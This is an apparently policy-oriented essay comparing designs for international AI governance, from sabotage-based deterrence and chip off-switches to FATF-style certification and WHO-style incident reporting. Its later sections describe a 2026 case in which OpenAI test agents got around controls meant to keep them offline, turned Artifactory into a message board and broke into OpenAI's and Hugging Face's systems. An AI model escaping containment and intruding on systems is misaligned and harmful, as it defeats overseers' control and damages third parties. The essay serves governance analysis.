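The notes argue that force must be available as a last resort because a single superintelligence could kill everyone, and that stating openly when it would be used makes misunderstandings less likely. If the danger is that great, even a considerable risk of war might be worth accepting. But a government that doubts the danger would see only the risk of war. The United States and China do not currently share the drafters' view. The drafters call the text an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

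Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, propose a version in which the United States and China would at first run the governing council alone. That fits the distribution of power, but neither country could outvote the other, so the council could not find either in breach without that country's consent.

The two sides would have to deter each other, as the United States and Russia did in nuclear arms control, where their treaties had no outside body to rule on violations. In 2019 the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), when Russia stopped inspections under New START, the United States cancelled Russian inspectors' visas, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons.

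In this kind of agreement, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops holding back. That can work if the cheater gains only a small advantage before its rival catches up. It would fail if a few months of secret work could produce an AI powerful enough to prevent the rival from responding.

### One international owner

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations a US plan to take dangerous nuclear work away from national governments. An international authority would have controlled uranium and owned or managed the plants that could make material for bombs. One attraction was that inspectors would not have to judge a government's intentions. Any national plant of that kind would break the rules, and if a government seized an international one, others would notice at once.

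Baruch also insisted that permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto in cases of atomic violations, so that none could shield itself from punishment. The Soviet Union refused. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

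Hatz reports several explanations for the failure, including growing Cold War hostility, fears about sovereignty and excessive secrecy. In one of the reviewed studies, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that a rival will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

People have since proposed similar ideas for AI. Wasil describes a proposal by Ian Hogarth, who chairs Britain's AI Security Institute, for a secure international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to work on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has supported an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A joint project might reduce the pressure to race, because members would share its results. It would still need inspectors to look for secret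 competitors, and someone to act against any they found.

Seizing an AI laboratory would also be more dangerous than seizing a nuclear plant. A government that took over a uranium plant in 1950 would have needed months or years to make many bombs, but one that seized a laboratory with a finished superintelligence could use it the same day.

Belfield proposes a less international option, a joint project between companies, the United States and its allies. It would be easier to set up, but China would have the same objection to it that the Soviet Union had to Baruch's plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if the United States tried to build superintelligence first, China would attack the project.

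### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their own strategy on that expectation. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. If one great power tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would damage the project, and no government would try because it would know this. The arrangement would need no treaty, and the veto would not matter.

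A government would escalate gradually, first spying on a rival's AI developers, then secretly corrupting their training data or making their chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and the final step would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to prevent. A large data centre could take three to five times as long to build deep underground as on the surface, and spies or hackers could still get in. To make the standoff safer, they recommend putting data centres far from cities, telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke an attack, and allowing inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. An inspection agency would therefore still be useful even if governments relied on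 threats for enforcement.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a stable standoff requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that these conditions would last. Better chips and algorithms would let developers do more with less equipment, and if the two sides kept threatening each other, the conflict could plausibly escalate.

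This version also lacks an advantage of nuclear deterrence, in which governments threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice. Here a government would have to attack first, based on intelligence about what a rival's software might soon be able to do. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side misread the evidence and attacked, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

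The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, and later bombed the country. Unlike Iran, China or the United States could respond to such attacks with nuclear weapons.

### Off-switches held by both sides

*If Anyone Builds It* and Hendrycks and colleagues both mention a penalty that requires no attack. Governments could agree to install switches that let either side shut down the other's data centres. A related method would make each chip depend on a digital licence that several governments had to renew. If a country broke the agreement, the others could withhold renewal and its chips would stop working.

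In the inequality based on Fred Iklé's argument, this design would raise q, the chance that others respond to a detected breach, because one government could act quickly and alone. The loss L would also be large. This is the only design here that could impose a heavy loss on a great power without force or the cooperation of many other countries.

Both governments would have to accept a serious danger in return. As more of a country's economy came to rely on AI, a rival could threaten to use the switch to get its way in an unrelated dispute, and a hacker might find a way to use it too. Limiting the switches to chips that train new models would reduce the damage, if engineers could reliably separate those from chips in everyday use. The switches would have no effect on older chips or any that a country made in secret, so inspectors would still have to find those.

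## AI bodies modelled on aviation, finance and public health

Some proposals for governing AI would work without foreign inspectors in data centres or a vote in the Security Council. Under one, each government would supervise its own developers and restrict trade with countries that supervised theirs poorly, much as governments restrict airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. Another, modelled on WHO's outbreak rules, would require governments to report dangerous AI incidents within hours.

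### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. They call this jurisdictional certification. It would leave out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. The scheme would work like this:

1. The organisation agrees on minimum standards with national regulators, companies and researchers.
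2. Each government writes the standards into its own law. For example, it might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has suitable laws and is able to enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse imports if an uncertified country supplied any of the AI that went into them.
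5. Certified countries can also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones.

The organisation would not penalise anyone itself. Similarly, the International Maritime Organization audits governments but has no enforcement powers, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country which kept buying from an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Governments usually hope that someone else will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but this condition would make punishment the default. That raises q, the chance that others respond to a detected breach, in the inequality based on Iklé's argument. But a stricter agreement is harder to start, and if one large market left, others could follow.

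Developers would deal mainly with their own government, which would make foreign officials less likely to learn their secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself. The states with the most advanced AI might get reserved seats on the organisation's board, as the states with the most advanced nuclear technology do at the IAEA.

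### How the finance blacklist works

The scheme also draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which later took on terrorist financing. FATF has about 40 members, a small staff in Paris and no founding treaty. Its 40 recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

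Experts from other governments assess each country's laws and whether those laws work in practice. A country with serious gaps goes on the "grey list" and agrees to fix them by set dates. The worst cases go on the "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to make their banks take extra care with blacklisted countries. It does not ask this for grey-listed countries, but many banks take extra care with them anyway, because their own regulators can punish them for handling criminal money.

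Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 developing and emerging economies and estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. In a 2016 study of bank payment messages, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. The effect on investment is hard to measure because a country often has other economic problems when it is listed. Robert Kudrle studied an earlier round of blacklists and found that they had no consistent effect on banking in tax havens.

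The lists seem to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF wanted. Changing what happens in practice is harder. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but only 9 per cent were effective at finding out who really owned companies. In ICAO's audits, countries also score better for having rules than for enforcing them.

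The lists also hurt people who have nothing to do with money laundering. Some banks avoid risk by dropping whole groups of customers, including charities and firms that migrants use to send money home. Some governments have used FATF's rules as an excuse to restrict campaign groups.

Poorer countries complain that FATF treats countries unequally. In 2016 assessors gave the United States a failing grade for letting people hide who owned its companies, but FATF has never put it on a list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but over the next two years its members did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. Politics can also keep a country on a list. India's foreign minister told members of his party in 2021 that his government had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors,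 which addresses part of the complaint.

### Who would refuse American AI?

A small group of countries could make AI certification valuable by restricting trade with uncertified countries. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the important steps in making advanced chips, and the United States and the EU are very large markets. If a country's AI companies gained $1 billion a year from lax rules and earned $10 billion a year abroad, the country would do better to tighten its rules if it would otherwise lose sales to certified countries that bought more than a tenth of those exports. The threat of losing trade should be especially strong for a country that wants to sell computing power abroad and has to import the chips.

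The United States would be much harder to penalise. It has no federal law that requires a licence to train a frontier model, and its accord with six developers is voluntary. California's frontier AI law, usually known as SB 53, does not require a licence either. The United States would therefore fail the standards that Trager and colleagues sketch, and every certified country would have to stop buying products made with American AI.

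Few governments would do that. When Japan stopped Thai airlines from adding routes, passengers could fly with other airlines. A European company that lost access to American models would have to use weaker ones or buy from China, which might not be certified either. The EU would be more likely to relax the standard or leave the scheme.

The proposal would begin with a smaller group and let it grow, while giving the leading AI states a larger say. That could bring in the United States if it wanted common rules and mainly disliked the terms, but it currently opposes the rules themselves. Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, has promised to keep seeking an agreement, although President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, officials in Brussels were hoping for a global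 deal after the American midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

AI services are also harder to stop at a border than aircraft. Someone can send a question to a model abroad and paste the answer into a report or software without the buyer ever knowing. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods and expect governments to need better export-control methods. They cite timber certification, in which auditors track wood through each company that handles it, and digital marks that show where a file came from.

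Audits of this kind might work for large companies, which sign contracts with AI suppliers and keep records, but the audits would miss most individuals and small firms. Governments could instead put the duty on cloud providers and payment companies, as they do with banks to fight money laundering. Those companies might become overcautious, as banks have, and drop customers from entire countries.

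Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after an import ban. The proposed licences would require developers to protect their models against copying, and data centres to report high-risk uses by their customers. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many users could run one on machines too small to need a licence. Certification could slow an uncertified country's work on its next model but do little to restrict the use of one that was already public.

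Even a willing government might struggle to hire the qualified staff it needs to earn a certificate. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had 36 people when its powers took effect in August 2026, according to The Next Web. Qualified staffing was also one of the weakest areas in ICAO's audits, even though aviation regulators don't have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

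### Standards that take longer than models last

On average, an ICAO standard takes effect about two years after its first formal review, but the process can take longer, even after a disaster. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people aboard. In November 2015, ICAO's Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes. It took effect in November 2018, more than four and a half years after the disappearance.

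AI developers replace their models much faster. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was in use by October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. Even if a company released a new model only every three months, a standard that took two years would arrive eight models later. Assessing countries' compliance is slow too. FATF took about ten years to complete its last full round of assessments and plans to take six for the next.

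Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and work out the standards separately. National regulators, who are closer to the developers, would help keep the standards up to date. A state with secret technical reasons for wanting a stricter standard could recommend it without explaining those reasons, much as states give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. Other states might reasonably be reluctant to adopt a costly rule without knowing the reasons for it.

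How much the delay matters depends on what the standard covers. A duty to test every model before release, or to employ enough qualified inspectors, doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. But a limit stated as a number of calculations becomes outdated as algorithms improve, so the organisation would have to revise it often. Faster revisions would leave governments less time to object, and the right to object is one reason they accept ICAO's standards.

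### Which AI incidents other countries should hear about

No international body receives reports of AI incidents the way WHO receives reports of disease outbreaks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires reports to the state's emergency agency. Neither law sets a threshold for notifying other governments.

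Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding this. An official would go through them in order:

| Criterion | What the official asks |
|---|---|
| Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| Immediate danger | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model, or did the developer lose control? |
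| Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? |
| Harm | What kind of harm has it done, and was the harm severe or catastrophic? |
| Spread | Do countries need to work together to contain it? |
| Permanence | Will lasting damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share? |

Based on the answers, officials escalate incidents that need a joint response, send alerts about those that others should know of, and discard the rest. They escalate any immediate danger directly, even if nobody has been hurt. This follows WHO's rule that governments must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

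Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know that someone has copied its model but be unable to see what the thief does with it. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the damage may be severe and irreversible by the time anyone can confirm it.

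SB 53 also sets a very high threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A clear number is easy to apply but can leave out serious incidents. Parts of the EU's law are harder to apply. For example, one trigger is a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer can't easily identify from a server log.

Some harm only becomes visible when officials add many small cases together. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour, according to a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. Millions of such images might justify an international response even if a single one might not. EU rules already require banks to count together computer failures that have the same cause.

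Other harms have no clear start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If officials treated that as an incident, they would be on constant alert. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and raising the alarm when the rate changes sharply.

They tested their criteria on ten incidents, some of them alleged or slightly altered. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The method worked best on sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI. One of the three that led to no action was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, although help with chemical weapons is supposed to trigger escalation at once. That result presumably depended on how much investigators knew about AI's part in the plot, and in a real emergency they might know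 very little.

### The Hugging Face break-in under outbreak rules

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case for such rules. OpenAI has explained that it was running cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model kept for internal research. It had switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, apparently to solve the tests.

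The trouble had started two months earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the order of events from a talk by OpenAI. Much of what happened involved Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. The agents had turned it into a message board.

WHO's rules require a report within 24 hours if an event meets two of four conditions, such as being unusual or able to cross borders. The table applies that test to the main dates.

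| Date in 2026 | What happened | Report due under a WHO-style rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training first reached the internet indirectly, through Artifactory | Yes, if anyone noticed, because it was unusual and could cross borders |
| 4 July | Agents overloaded Artifactory; OpenAI fixed a previously unknown flaw they had used and told the supplier | Yes, by 5 July if officials assessed it the same day |
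| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | Yes, but nobody had confirmed whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible | Yes, by 21 July |

WHO's rules require governments to report. In this case, the US government would have had to report, since both companies are American. But OpenAI had the evidence, so the rule would work only if American law also required OpenAI to tell the government quickly. If OpenAI and the government each had 24 hours to report, the international body might not hear for two days.

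The deadline's starting point would matter even more. WHO's 24 hours begin when a government has assessed the event, so a developer that investigates slowly could obey a similar rule and still report too late. OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. It missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). A stricter rule could start the deadline period when staff first see signs that a model has left its test environment, but this would cause more false alarms.

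A report on 5 July could still have made a difference, because the agents attacked Hugging Face later. Details of the flaw OpenAI had just fixed would not have been enough to stop the agents, since they found another. But a regulator who knew agents had broken out once could have asked why OpenAI was still running them with so few restrictions. An international body with powers like WHO's could only have advised OpenAI to stop.

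Under rules like WHO's, Hugging Face's announcement would have counted as an unofficial report, and the international body would have asked the government concerned to verify it. But the body would not have known which government to ask, so it would have had to write to every country with a frontier developer. OpenAI itself did not know the answer for another four days.

The case looks simpler under the eight criteria because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Loss of control is one of the immediate dangers, so officials would escalate the case without having to measure the harm.

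The laws already in force were less clear about whether the hack had to be reported. California decided that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch argues that the AI Act required this but may not cover future incidents (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). Hennis doubts that the report was required at all (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). One reason for the uncertainty is that the Act may not apply to a model that escapes during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

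OpenAI did not file a formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not make clear how bad an incident has to be to count as serious. A government could use the same vagueness in an international body's rules to avoid reporting to it.

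### What a report would cost

OpenAI faced investigations after its part in the break-in became public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one in September and had subpoenaed the company by early October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating several developers too. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta sued the company in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards. The EU could also fine OpenAI under the AI Act.

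Most of these costs come from the break-in rather than the report, and hiding the break-in could have made them worse. OpenAI may also have gained something by being open. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stricter law would also apply to its competitors.

The US government would have different reasons to keep quiet. A detailed report could show China what an unreleased American model can do and how it got past American defences. It would also strengthen the case for global rules that the administration opposes, and other countries might respond by restricting American AI. In return, the United States would get little that its own companies and agencies could not provide, whereas a poor country that reports an outbreak has a chance of receiving doctors and vaccines.

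Whether a developer does better to report an incident or hide it depends on how likely others are to find out. Suppose it loses 10 by reporting, while hiding the incident loses it 30 if others find out and nothing if they don't. Reporting is then better for the developer only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. If agents break into another company, that chance might be 0.8, so the expected loss from hiding is 24. If the agents never leave the developer's own network, the chance might be 0.1, and the expected loss is only 3.

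Protection for whistleblowers could change the second result. If it raised the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.4, the average loss from hiding would be 12, and the developer would do better to report. The other way to encourage reporting is to reduce the developer's loss from it. ICAO's rules require states to investigate serious near misses to prevent accidents, without assigning blame. AI regulators could promise not to use a developer's report against it in court. A broader promise of immunity would be harder to justify, because it could prevent lawsuits against careless developers.

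### Declaring an AI emergency

WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency even if the affected country objects. Nobody has equivalent authority to declare an AI emergency. An official who did could advise companies everywhere on which passwords to cancel and which flaws to fix, and ask cloud providers to look for copies of a stolen or escaped model. Governments and companies could ignore these recommendations, just as they can ignore WHO's travel advice.

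Outbreak procedures, with their deadlines of 24 and 48 hours, would also be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The agents went from a foothold in one small part of the company's systems to full control of several groups of its computers in less than 13 hours. Companies and national cybersecurity agencies would have to warn one another without waiting for an international official.

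A declaration would make more sense for a danger that lasts for weeks, such as a stolen model that criminals in several countries are using. It would also need safeguards against false alarms, because hospitals and other services that rely on a model could suffer if an official advised everyone to switch it off and the danger turned out to be small.

### Where the disease comparison fails

AI developers and their governments both have a reason to play down an incident that might force them to withdraw a model. The developer earns money from its models, and its government may be counting on the same models for economic growth or military strength. A government may also hide a disease outbreak to protect trade, but no one owns the virus, and the government doesn't expect to make money from it.

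Having an owner also makes an AI system easier to govern in some ways. OpenAI could stop its agents and had records of what they had done, whereas no government can switch off a virus or read a log of everyone it has infected. Courts can make a company pay for harm its models cause.

A second difference is that outsiders can learn of a disease outbreak more easily than of an incident inside an AI developer. People with an unknown disease go to doctors, and some of those doctors will talk to journalists or to colleagues abroad. When OpenAI's agents were breaking into the company's own systems in July, nobody outside could have known. Hugging Face noticed the attack on itself, but an incident that stays inside a developer has no outside victim to report it.

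AI developers sometimes lack information that outsiders have. Gomez and Machado mention government influence campaigns that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered, although the campaigns left no sign in any AI company's systems. An international body would therefore need information from both developers and outsiders, but intelligence agencies share what they know only when it suits them.

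National regulators can fill part of the gap because, unlike WHO, they can demand records. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their agents' break-ins insufficient and asked for more. California's subpoena went further by ordering OpenAI to answer. An international body that relied on reports from governments would get such evidence only if the regulator that collected it was willing and legally able to share it.
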